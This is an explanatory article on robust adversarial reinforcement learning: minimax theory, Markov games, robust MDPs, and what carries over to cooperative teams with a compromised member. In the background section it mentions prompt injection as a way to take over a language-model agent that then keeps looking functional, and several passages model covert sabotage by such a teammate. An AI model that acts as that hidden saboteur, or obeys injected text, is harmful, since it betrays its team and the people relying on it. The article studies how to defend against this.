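# Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, and what carries over when the adversary is a teammate

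## Background: one agent against disturbances, and a team with a compromised member

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a second agent alongside the first. The second agent disturbs the first, for instance by pushing a simulated walking robot off balance, and earns reward when the first one fails. This practice is meant to help the first agent cope better with slippery floors, extra weight and other conditions missing from its training.

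The method comes from robot control, where a single agent faces disturbances from outside. Many other systems are teams, such as fleets of vehicles, swarms of robots, and groups of language-model agents that divide up a job. In a team, trouble can also come from inside, because a member may malfunction or an attacker may take it over. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, mention prompt injection as one route, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads. The affected member keeps acting and looks functional to the others. Which guarantees and practical lessons from the single-agent case still hold for such a team?

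### One agent

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state s, such as the joint angles and velocities of a robot. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns each state either one action (a deterministic policy) or a probability for each available action (a stochastic policy).

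The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. We can also read γ as the probability that the task continues for one more step.

Every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stays the same over time. A lone agent therefore never needs to choose its actions at random, however random its environment is. It may need to once something in that environment works against it.

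### Two agents with opposite rewards

A Markov game extends the MDP to several agents, so the next state and the rewards depend on the actions of all of them. Lloyd Shapley defined these games in 1953 and proved that they have an equilibrium in policies that do not change over time (Solan and Vieille, 2015, *Stochastic games*). In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed using them in place of the MDP wherever a learning agent shares its environment with others.

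RARL uses the two-player zero-sum case, in which the protagonist is the agent in training and the adversary is a learned agent whose reward is the negative of the protagonist's. R(μ, ν) is the protagonist's expected return when the protagonist follows policy μ and the adversary follows policy ν, so the adversary's expected return is −R(μ, ν). If the adversary has only one available action, the game reduces to an MDP. A game with one state and one step is a matrix game, which a single table of payoffs describes completely.

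A player's best response is the policy that does best when the other players' policies are fixed. Finding it is an ordinary single-agent problem, because the other players can then be treated as part of the environment. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone.

A policy's result depends on its opponent, so Littman rates each policy by its result against its worst-case opponent. The highest rating any policy can reach is the max-min value, the most a side can guarantee itself when it fixes its policy first and the adversary then responds. The min-max value is the lowest result to which the adversary can hold that side when the adversary fixes its policy first and the side then responds. The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, because a side does at least as well responding to a known policy as it does fixing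 its own policy first.

In a small example, a robot braces to the left or right at the same moment as an adversary pushes from one of those sides. The numbers are the robot's payoffs.

| | Push from the left | Push from the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Brace left** | +1 | −1 |
| **Brace right** | −1 | +1 |

If the robot always braces left, the adversary pushes from the right and the robot gets −1. Always bracing right also gives −1, so the max-min value among deterministic policies is −1. The min-max value is +1, because a robot that knows the side of the push can always brace correctly.

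If the robot braces left with probability p, it expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against a push from the left and 1 − 2p against a push from the right. It can guarantee only the smaller of these, which is −0.4 at p = 0.7. The best choice is p = 0.5, where both are 0. By the same calculation, the adversary can hold the robot to an expected 0 by pushing from each side half the time. So when both players may randomise, the two values are both 0. This game is equivalent to matching pennies, for which *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) gives the same solution.

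The values are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum matrix game, a result known as the minimax theorem. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, explain it in terms of secrecy. Even if each player knows the other's strategy, the first can guarantee an expected gain of at least a certain amount, and the second can guarantee an expected loss of at most the same amount. The outcome of the coin toss must stay secret, however. If the adversary saw which side the robot braced before choosing a side itself, it would succeed every time, and randomising would be useless.

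Littman showed how much this matters in a simplified soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Littman trained one policy against a randomly moving opponent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each state. The policy won 99.4% of its games against a random opponent. Littman then froze it and trained a challenger to beat it, and the policy won none of their 5,500 games. Q-learning is designed to find deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. Littman's own algorithm, minimax-Q, optimises against the opponent's worst reply and can learn a stochastic policy. Its best policy won 37.5% of games against its own challenger, short of the 50% that an optimal policy should win.

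### A team with one reward

In a cooperative team all members receive the same reward. The usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes as the tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

- I is the set of agents, S the set of states, and Aᵢ the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action **a** consists of one action from each agent.
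- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** takes the world from state s to state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and the function O gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action.
- H is the number of steps, and γ is the discount factor as before.

Each agent may see only part of the state. Agent i has its own policy πᵢ, which chooses an action based on that agent's history hᵢ of past actions and observations. The probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities, π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ). This limits how the team can coordinate. For example, two teammates cannot go left together half the time and right together the other half unless they both see a random signal that tells them which way to go. Such a signal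 is called shared randomness, and its absence will matter once an opponent plays against the team.

Partial observation also greatly increases the number of possible policies. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, then over three steps each agent can face seven different observation histories. Each agent therefore has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and the pair has 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps the pair has 2⁶², more than four quintillion. Amato notes that a Dec-POMDP always has a deterministic optimal joint policy, so agents that are all loyal have no need to randomise.

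Most researchers make learning easier by giving the agents extra information during training, an approach called centralised training for decentralised execution. In a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the true state, the other agents' policies, or an estimate of the joint value of everyone's actions. After training, each agent acts on its own history alone. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to the team decision theory of the 1950s and remarks that nobody seems to have defined it formally. In practice, the term covers any use during training of information that the agents will lack when they act.

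### Three places for an adversary

In RARL, the adversary is an outside force on one agent. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots this way in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, including a one-legged hopper that moved its own joints while the adversary applied a force to its foot. Both players observe the full state and act at the same time, and if the protagonist receives r, the adversary receives −r. The protagonist keeps control of its whole body throughout. It is also a single decision-maker, which is the case covered by the equality of max-min and min-max.

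The adversary can instead be an outside opponent who faces a team. Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022) study this game in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*. The n teammates all receive the same reward, and the adversary receives minus the sum of their rewards. Everyone sees the state and knows who the opponent is.

A Nash equilibrium guarantees less for a team facing an opponent than for a single agent facing one, because the team's equilibrium policy can be much worse than its best policy. Suppose two teammates each earn 2 if both take door B, 1 if both take door A, and nothing if they split up, whatever the opponent does. Both taking door A is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone, but switching together would double their reward.

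The adversary can also be a member of the team. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) models this by giving each agent a hidden type, which marks it as loyal or compromised for the length of an episode. Whenever a compromised agent's own policy picks an action, the adversary replaces it with another. The environment then computes the shared reward from the actions actually taken. As in RARL, the adversary's objective is the team's return with the sign flipped, so if the team collects 20, the adversary scores −20.

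The loyal teammates see much less. They get one reward for the joint action, so they cannot tell from it who contributed what. A low reward may come from a compromised teammate, a clumsy but loyal one, or bad luck. In Li and colleagues' model, loyal teammates can use full information during training, but when they act they have only their partial observations and do not know anyone else's type. Sun and Wang give the team more information. As a simplification, their team has one central policy, which observes the state, the reward and the joint action it planned, but not which members are compromised or what they did instead.

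The table sets the three positions side by side.

| | Outside force on one agent | Outside opponent facing a team | Compromised teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protagonist** | One agent | All members of the team | The loyal teammates |
| **The adversary controls** | Forces on the agent's body | Its own separate actions | The actions of a team member |
| **Does the protagonist know who the adversary is?** | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

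A team can depend heavily on one member. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked one agent in a team that played battles in the video game StarCraft II. They altered what the agent observed so that its own policy chose bad actions, which gives an attacker less control than replacing the actions directly. The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%.

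The team also loses what a compromised teammate would ordinarily contribute. Li and colleagues used a StarCraft battle of four soldiers against three. With one of the four compromised, three loyal soldiers face three enemies and a saboteur on their own side. No policy the loyal soldiers follow can replace the fourth's contribution, so a fair measure of their robustness compares them with the best that three can do rather than with the score of an intact team.

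Li and colleagues point out that a team with a compromised member, unlike a fully loyal one, may have no equilibrium in deterministic policies, so the need to randomise returns. Sun and Wang prove that whether their centrally controlled team needs to randomise depends on what the compromised members see. If they see the planned joint action before they overwrite their part of it, some deterministic plan is as good as any random one, for the same reason that tossing a coin doesn't help a robot whose adversary watches it brace. If they cannot see the planned action, randomising can be essential.

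The team's problem reduces to RARL's if the loyal teammates know who is compromised, all see the full state, and have shared randomness. They can then act as a single player whose action is the joint action of the loyal members. By definition, this leaves a two-player zero-sum Markov game, so any theorem about such games applies to the team unchanged. Teams that act separately on partial observations, without knowing who the traitor is, meet none of these conditions. Without shared randomness, the max-min value can fall below the min-max value, and without knowing who is compromised, each loyal teammate has to guess whom to trust. A part of RARL may not carry over if it depends on a condition the team lacks.

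## How RARL trains an agent against a learned disturbance

A robot that learns to walk in a simulator may fall over in the real world because the simulator gets the friction, masses or motors slightly wrong. Control engineers faced this problem before reinforcement learning researchers did, because they design controllers from mathematical models that never match the machine exactly. RARL borrows their central idea of treating an error in the model as an extra force acting on the machine.

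### From H-infinity control to a learned disturber

Engineers call this approach H∞ ("H-infinity") control. They treat the gap between a machine's real state and the state its model predicts as the effect of an outside disturbance, w. Another quantity, z, measures the error that the controller should keep small, such as the tilt of a pole. The disturbance depends on what the machine is doing, so it isn't random noise. Extra friction, for instance, always opposes the motion. Engineers therefore design for the worst disturbance rather than an average one.

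The design ensures that the controlled machine amplifies a disturbance into the error z by a factor of at most β. (Control theorists usually write γ, which is the discount factor here.) A modelling error turns z back into a disturbance. The small gain theorem guarantees stability for every stable modelling error that does so by a factor below 1/β. With β = 2, that factor is below 0.5, so a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop. One worst-case calculation therefore covers a range of wrong models, including ones the designer did not anticipate.

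Finding such a controller means solving a zero-sum game. The controller tries to minimise the total of z² − β²w² over time, and an imagined opponent picks w to maximise it. The term β²w² penalises the opponent for the force it uses.

Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (conference paper 2000, journal article 2005) brought this game into reinforcement learning. Their system has an actor that chooses the control u, a disturber that chooses w, and a critic that estimates future reward. The reward in state x is r(x, u) + β²w², which the actor maximises and the disturber minimises. The β²w² term again penalises the disturber for using force. If β is too small, the penalty is too weak for the game to have a solution.

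Morimoto and Doya tested the method on a simulated pendulum. In a simplified linear version, the learned controller converged to the H∞ solution, though training started from a controller that already kept the pendulum stable. In the full version, the controller had to swing the pendulum upright. They trained with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then tested at 3 kg and 0.3. The robust controller still succeeded, but a standard reinforcement learning controller failed. On the original pendulum, however, the robust controller needed more swings than the standard one.

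*Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes H∞-style games as giving strong guarantees but as intractable beyond low-dimensional systems. A pendulum has two state variables, while some simulated walking robots have 17. Pinto and colleagues kept the game but trained neural networks to play both sides instead of solving it exactly. They also replaced the penalty on force with a cap, so RARL's adversary can push without penalty up to a set maximum. They did not prove a counterpart of the small gain theorem for this version, so the evidence for RARL's robustness is experimental.

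### Aiming at the worst outcomes

Pinto and colleagues begin with a robot whose simulator is wrong in some unknown way. Let ρ be the return that a policy earns in one possible version of the world, with its own masses and friction. A policy with a high average ρ may still fail in many versions. They aim instead for a high conditional value at risk:

ρ_RC = E[ρ | ρ ≤ Q_α(ρ)]

Here Q_α(ρ) is the α-quantile, the return that a fraction α of the versions fall below. With 100 equally likely versions and α = 0.1, ρ_RC is the average return over the ten worst.

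An earlier method, EPOpt, estimates this quantity by varying parameters such as mass and friction and selecting the worst trials, so the designer has to list everything that might be wrong. In RARL, the adversary looks for the bad trials instead, and its maximum force takes the place of α. A stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile. If the adversary has no force, RARL becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

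This reading is an analogy, since Pinto and colleagues derive no rule for turning a force limit into a percentile. The two quantities also treat probability differently. Conditional value at risk weighs each bad outcome by how likely it is, whereas an adversary can repeat the most damaging push it has found, however rarely nature would produce it. What RARL actually aims for is the max-min value of the game:

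max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν)

As before, μ is the protagonist's policy, ν is the adversary's, and R is the protagonist's expected return. Pinto and colleagues rejected exact methods because these methods would have to solve a matrix game for each data point, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of actions.

### The training loop

RARL approximates a solution by training the two players in turns:

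1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
2. Run a batch of trials in the simulator with both players acting at once. At every step, record the state, both actions and both rewards.
3. Update the protagonist. Pass the states, its own actions and its own rewards to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and leave the adversary unchanged. Do steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. Swap roles. Run new trials with the improved protagonist, and update the adversary on its own actions and rewards while the protagonist stays unchanged. Do this a fixed number of times too.
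5. Go back to step 2, and continue until the policies settle or the training budget runs out.

Because one player stays fixed, each turn is an ordinary single-agent problem, and existing algorithms work without modification. A turn lasts a set number of updates, so neither player needs to reach a best response before the other starts learning again.

The adversary has to keep learning too. Pinto and colleagues warn that a protagonist trained against a fixed adversary could overfit to one pattern of pushes. They don't prove that the loop converges, and training can become unstable, for example when the adversary learns faster than the protagonist.

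The RARL experiments updated the policies with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can change a policy. Each policy was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

### Five robots and the forces on them

Pinto and colleagues tried the method on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They used their knowledge of each robot's weak spots to choose where the adversary could push.

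| Task | What the protagonist controls | Where the adversary pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **InvertedPendulum** | A cart that must keep a pole upright | The centre of the pole |
| **HalfCheetah** | A two-legged runner with six powered joints | The torso and both feet |
| **Swimmer** | A three-part body with two powered joints, in thick fluid | The centre of the body |
| **Hopper** | A one-legged robot with three powered joints | The foot |
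| **Walker2d** | A two-legged walker with six powered joints | Both feet |

In the pendulum task, a learned adversary can fit its push to the state of the cart and pole, which random shoving cannot do. When the cart is still and the pole is leaning, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel. The cart must then speed up to stay under the pole, and it may run off the end of its track. A push the other way would do less damage, because the cart could recover by slowing down.

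The hopper's adversary also times its pushes. While the robot is in the air, the adversary pushes horizontally against its motion. When the foot is on the ground, the adversary pushes upwards, which counteracts gravity and reduces the foot's grip. These examples come from selected moments, and Pinto and colleagues did not measure how much each tactic hurt performance.

### Tests with a new adversary and a changed body

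Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL, each from a different random seed, and compared them with policies that TRPO trained without an adversary. Both methods ran for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks.

Pinto and colleagues also tested resistance to attack by freezing each finished protagonist and training a new adversary against it. RARL's policies held up better than the baseline's. This is the least surprising of the results because, as the researchers note, RARL's policies had trained against similar adversaries.

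Changes to the robot or the ground are a harder test, because neither method was trained on them. Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the pendulum, and for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d they varied the mass of the torso and also the friction. RARL's policies kept more of their reward than the baseline's did. When mass and friction changed together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL scored higher for most combinations. The tests excluded Swimmer because changes in mass or friction hardly affect it.

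The idea that modelling errors act like forces explains only part of this result. Higher friction resembles a force on the foot, where the hopper's adversary pushes. A heavier torso resembles extra forces on the torso, where the adversaries for Hopper and Walker2d cannot push. The idea therefore does not by itself predict the robustness to torso mass that experiments found in those two tasks.

The comparison also cannot separate the benefit of a learned adversary from the benefit of training with any disturbance, because the TRPO baseline was trained with none. Pinto and colleagues argue against random disturbances but report no policy trained with them. They also report no policy trained on varied masses and friction, a method known as domain randomisation.

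### Does RARL win when nobody is pushing?

Pinto and colleagues also claim that RARL outperforms the baseline with no adversary present. If that is right, robustness comes free or better than free, unlike on Morimoto and Doya's pendulum. The answer depends on whether one compares the best policies or the average ones. These are the scores of the best policy from each method, with standard deviations:

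| Task | TRPO alone | RARL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **InvertedPendulum** | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 | 0 |
| **HalfCheetah** | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +351 |
| **Swimmer** | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −4 |
| **Hopper** | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −24 |
| **Walker2d** | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +436 |

RARL's best policy is about 7% better on HalfCheetah and 8% better on Walker2d. It ties on the pendulum, where both methods probably reach the maximum score, and is about 1% worse on Swimmer and Hopper. On this measure, the claim holds on two of the five tasks.

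RARL's advantage is clearer in the averages over all 50 seeds. Its mean reward is higher on all four tasks for which Pinto and colleagues plot training curves. They left out the pendulum, on which both methods did about equally well. On Hopper, RARL's results also vary much less from seed to seed.

Both comparisons can be right because reinforcement learning results vary from one training run to the next. Pinto and colleagues write that only a small fraction of ordinary training runs on Walker2d produce a stable walk. In an invented example, TRPO produces 25 Hopper policies that score 3,600 and 25 that score 1,000, while RARL produces 40 that score 3,590 and 10 that score 1,000. TRPO has the better best policy, but RARL has the higher mean, 3,072 against 2,300, because fewer of its runs fail.

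The choice of measure therefore depends on how many runs the user can do. On an undisturbed Hopper, RARL would not help someone who can do 50 runs and keep the best, but someone who can do only one could expect a better result with it. Neither measure shows a large loss of nominal performance, which is a weaker claim than the original one but better supported.

### RARL among newer methods

These results date from 2017 and were hard to compare with later work. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RRLS* that robust reinforcement learning still lacked standard benchmarks. In more recent comparisons, RARL is solid but no longer the best method.

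*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares RARL with three of its successors and a new method, RACER. All five used soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer learning algorithm than TRPO. Wu and colleagues froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it, as Pinto and colleagues had done. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations over five seeds.

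| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RARL** | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| **MixedNE-LD** (adds noise to the updates) | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| **CAT** (adjusts the adversary's strength on a schedule) | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
| **QARL** (adjusts the adversary's rationality on a schedule) | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
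| **RACER** (restrains the adversary when the robot is close to falling) | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RARL beats MixedNE-LD and CAT on every task and roughly matches QARL. RACER scores highest on every task, but with only five seeds and such wide spreads, only some of the gaps are convincing. SAC trained and tested without an adversary scored 261, 119, 275 and 498.5, so RARL's protagonists did about as well under attack as SAC did without one. This may be because the protagonists are robust or because the new adversaries were not very strong.

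Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison in *RobustRLlib*, a software library of 17 robust algorithms. It includes two versions of RARL, one built on TRPO and one on the related algorithm PPO. On the three robots with legs from the 2017 experiments, the adversary pushes at the same points as in the original, with a force of at most 5 newtons. Chen and colleagues score policies on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 is a strong reference policy.

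RARL is grouped with domain randomisation because both change the physical world in which the agent trains. Under changed conditions, methods in this group scored on average 6.6 points higher than the same learning algorithms without the robust training (95% interval 3.8 to 9.6). This average combines only two methods and does not show RARL's gain separately.

Chen and colleagues also tested four kinds of change separately on Hopper. Among methods that learn by interacting with the simulator, domain randomisation built on SAC did best when the robot's dynamics changed and when signals arrived late. ATLA-SA, whose learned adversary distorts what the agent observes, did best when observations or actions were disturbed. RARL did not lead in any category, including changed dynamics, which it was designed to handle.

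The comparison was not quite even. Three of the five dynamics tests changed motor strength, which domain randomisation had also varied during training. SAC-based methods generally did better than PPO-based ones on the walking robots anyway, and ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps against RARL's 2 million. Still, a designer who knows which physical quantities are uncertain has good reason to try varying them directly first, and RARL is most appealing when nobody can list those quantities.

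RARL also needed adjustments outside its original tasks. On the walking robots, Chen and colleagues gave both players equal turns from the start. In a car-racing game, their TRPO version gave the protagonist five turns for each of the adversary's, introduced the adversary only after the first 300,000 steps, and set its force to zero with probability one half.

Another new library, *RoAd-RL* by Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), has "Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" in its subtitle but does not test RARL. It covers attacks on an agent's observations and defences that filter those observations after training. Mohan and colleagues leave adversarial training and multi-agent learning to future work. Their results show that a defence can make an agent perform worse under attack. Averaged over several attack sizes, one agent in a moon-landing game kept 79% of its normal score under a simple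 attack. With a filter that clips unusual observations, its score under the same attack fell below zero.

### Lessons to test on teams

The single-agent work suggests four lessons for a team with a compromised member. Pinto and colleagues prove none of them in their paper, and the conditions for each are different in a team.

- Alternating training works. It produced useful policies in all five original tasks, where each turn trained one player against one fixed opponent. In a team, several loyal teammates may learn during the same turn, and each then faces partners who are changing.
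- The adversary's strength must be limited. Pinto and colleagues warn that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from succeeding, but they report no experiment that varies the force. A compromised teammate has no limit in newtons, so a designer needs another way to restrain it in training.
- Robustness spreads to changes that were absent from training. The evidence is the set of tests with new masses and friction. Whether practice against one kind of sabotage also protects a team against another is a separate question, because sabotage need not resemble a physical force.
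- Nominal performance does not suffer. This held on average over seeds, with small losses for the best policies on two tasks. A walking robot loses little by bracing for a push, but teammates who learn to distrust each other may cooperate less well even when everyone is loyal.

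## What the adversary may perturb: forces, dynamics, actions, or a teammate's moves

RARL's adversary applies forces to a robot's body. Other methods let the adversary change how the environment responds or which action the agent carries out. A compromised teammate changes one part of a team's joint action. We can treat each case as a game between a protagonist and an adversary with opposite rewards. Shapley's 1953 theorem covers such games when each side has a single decision-maker. The cases differ in how the adversary's choice combines with the protagonist's, which determines whether the protagonist ever needs to act at random.

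### Shapley's value operator

The minimax theorem deals with a single table of payoffs. In a Markov game, a move also affects which state comes next, so the immediate payoff is not enough. Shapley's solution was to add the future to the table. Suppose V(s′) is a guess at what each state s′ is worth to the protagonist. For state s, build a table whose entry for protagonist action a and adversary action b is

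r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. This table is an ordinary matrix game, so it has a value. Shapley's operator, T, replaces the guess V(s) with that value in every state at once.

Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, gives a small example with γ = 0.5. Each player has two moves. If both choose their first move, the protagonist gets 3 and play continues. If both choose their second, the protagonist gets 1 and play continues. If they choose differently, the protagonist gets nothing, then or later. With v as the current guess at the game's worth, the table is:

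| | Adversary's first move | Adversary's second move |
|---|---|---|
| **Protagonist's first move** | 3 + 0.5v | 0 |
| **Protagonist's second move** | 0 | 1 + 0.5v |

Starting from v = 0, the table's value is 0.75. Putting 0.75 back into the table gives 0.977, the next round gives 1.043, and the sequence settles at about 1.070. At that point the protagonist's best policy is to choose the first move about 30% of the time.

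The sequence settles because the operator is a contraction, which means that it brings any two guesses closer together. If no entry of a table changes by more than d, its value changes by at most d, because each player can keep the old strategy and lose no more than that. Now take two guesses that differ by at most d in every state. The guesses enter the tables only through the future term, which γ multiplies, so the entries differ by at most γd. The new guesses therefore also differ by at most γd:

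‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖

Here ‖·‖ is the largest difference in any state. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce any initial error to below 1% of its original size. There can be only one limit, because another round would have to bring two different limits closer together while leaving each unchanged, which is impossible.

*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) shows that the players can guarantee this limit. Suppose the game ends after t steps and the players then receive the limit value of the state they have reached. By playing the best random choice from each state's table, the protagonist secures the limit value of the starting state. The real game differs only after step t, and discounting shrinks that difference toward zero as t grows. The same argument applies to the adversary, so the max-min and min-max values are equal, and both players can reach them with policies that depend only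 on the current state. Shapley's version had a chance of stopping at every step instead of a discount factor, which Raghavan notes is equivalent.

RARL's players choose forces from a continuous range. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) uses an extension of Shapley's theorem that allows this if the ranges are bounded and the rewards and transitions vary smoothly enough. RARL's cap on the adversary's force provides one of those bounds. The extension still assumes a finite number of states, which a simulated robot does not have. The theorem also shows that a solution exists, but not that RARL's training loop will find it.

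For a team, the important condition is that each side has one decision-maker. Raghavan reports that Fink and Takahashi independently proved that games with many players, each with its own reward, also have Nash equilibria in policies that depend only on the state. But an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the game has a single value, and teammates who choose separately can have a max-min value below their min-max value.

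### Robust MDPs: an adversary that picks the dynamics

An adversary can also choose the rules by which the world moves from state to state. A robust MDP has a set U of possible transition models in place of one, such as a model for every weight a vehicle might have. The agent looks for the policy with the best return under the worst model in the set:

max over π of min over P in U of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

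A step-by-step method like Shapley's solves this problem exactly if the set is rectangular. In a rectangular set, the choice of transition probabilities for one state and action places no limit on the choice for any other. The worst case then breaks up into separate small problems:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here U(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities for that state and action. The operator contracts by γ for the same reason as before. In this form the adversary picks p after the agent picks a, so the agent gains nothing by randomising.

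Many real uncertainties are not rectangular. Suppose a delivery robot carries an unknown load over a hill and then over ice. With a heavy load it loses 4 points on the hill but none on the ice, where the weight helps it grip. With a light load it loses 4 points only on the ice, so the trip loses 4 points either way. The step-by-step method assumes a heavy load on the hill and a light one on the ice, and predicts a loss of 8. This estimate is safe because the true loss is never higher, but the same load can't be both heavy and light, and a policy trained on that assumption may be too cautious. Tessler and colleagues note that Mannor, Mebel and Xu extended the theory in 2012 to some uncertainty sets whose parts depend on each other.

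RARL's adversary chooses a new force at every step, so it has the freedom that a rectangular uncertainty set allows. It can imitate a heavy torso at one moment and a light one the next. RARL can therefore prepare a robot for combinations of errors that no single wrong model would produce.

### When the adversary sometimes replaces the action

Tessler and colleagues pointed out that it is often unclear where a robust MDP's set of models should come from, and that the theory does not easily extend to neural networks. RARL avoided both problems, but it had no guarantees and needed a simulator in which the designer could apply forces. Their own approach leaves the environment unchanged and lets the adversary alter the agent's chosen action before it is executed. They call this an action-robust MDP and define two versions.

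In the probabilistic version, the agent's chosen action goes ahead with probability 1 − α, and the adversary's action replaces it with probability α. This resembles a sudden shove that overrides what the robot was doing. As a zero-sum Markov game, it has the reward

r(s, a, b) = (1 − α) r(s, a) + α r(s, b)

and its transition probabilities combine in the same way. No term contains both a and b, because at any one step only one of the two actions happens. Shapley's table therefore splits into a part that only the agent affects and a part that only the adversary affects. If Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for an action plus the discounted value of what follows, then

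V(s) = (1 − α) · max over a of Q(s, a) + α · min over b of Q(s, b)

One action always achieves the maximum, so the agent has a deterministic optimal policy. Tessler and colleagues prove this and also prove that the max-min and min-max values are equal when both players use only deterministic policies. Many zero-sum games, including the bracing robot's, do not have this property.

In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest Q. The adversary affects that choice by changing what the states the agent might reach are worth. Suppose a robot can take a cliff path, where the right next action earns 10 and the worst earns −50, or an inland path, where the right action earns 6 and the worst earns 0. An ordinary agent takes the cliff path. With α = 0.1, the cliff path is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 and the inland path 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the robust agent goes inland. With only one step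 left, both agents would act identically.

The probabilistic version is also a robust MDP. Its set of models contains every mixture of 1 − α parts of the true dynamics and α parts of the dynamics under some substitute policy, with the rewards mixed in the same way. Tessler and colleagues show that this set is rectangular. The designer chooses only α, which determines the set. However, the set contains only disturbances that the agent's own actions could cause. If no command to a robot's motors would tip it sideways, this training will not prepare it for a gust that does.

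Tessler and colleagues solve the game with an algorithm that repeats two steps. The first computes the agent's best response to the current adversary. The second finds the action that would do most damage in each state and moves the adversary's policy a fraction η of the way towards it. They prove that the distance to the game's value shrinks in every round by a factor of at least

1 − η + γη

With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, the factor 1 − η + ηγ is 1 − 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. The factor has this form because each update keeps a share 1 − η of the adversary's old policy, which leaves that share of the error unchanged, and replaces the remaining share η, which multiplies that share of the error by γ.

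| η | Factor per round (γ = 0.9) | Rounds to cut the error below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.90 | 44 |
| **0.5** | 0.95 | 90 |
| **0.1** | 0.99 | 459 |

Smaller steps are slower under this guarantee. Tessler and colleagues expect them to tolerate errors better but leave the analysis to future work. The proof assumes that each round computes an exact best response, which training with neural networks does not do.

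### When the adversary shifts the action

In the noisy version, the adversary partly alters every action. The agent picks a, the adversary picks b, and the robot carries out (1 − α)a + αb. Tessler and colleagues compare this to a constant force, such as that of extra weight. Because the reward now depends on a and b together, the payoff table no longer splits into one part for the agent and another for the adversary.

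They prove with a one-state example that the agent may need to randomise. The action is a number between −1 and 1 and the reward is its square, so the agent does well at either end and badly in the middle. A driver who can pass an obstacle on either side, but must not hit it, has a similar problem. Take α = 0.25. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, the executed action is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the reward is 0.25. Always playing −1 gives the same result. If the agent tosses a coin between 1 and −1, the adversary does not know which way to push. The expected reward is then

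(1 − α)² + α²b²

The adversary can do no better than b = 0, which leaves the agent with 0.5625, more than twice as much.

The adversary's half of the algorithm is also harder in the noisy version, because the adversary has to solve a small game in each state. In the probabilistic version, it looks for the most damaging action without considering what the agent will do. Convergence by a factor of γ per round is still possible in the noisy version, but it is no longer proven for the simple update.

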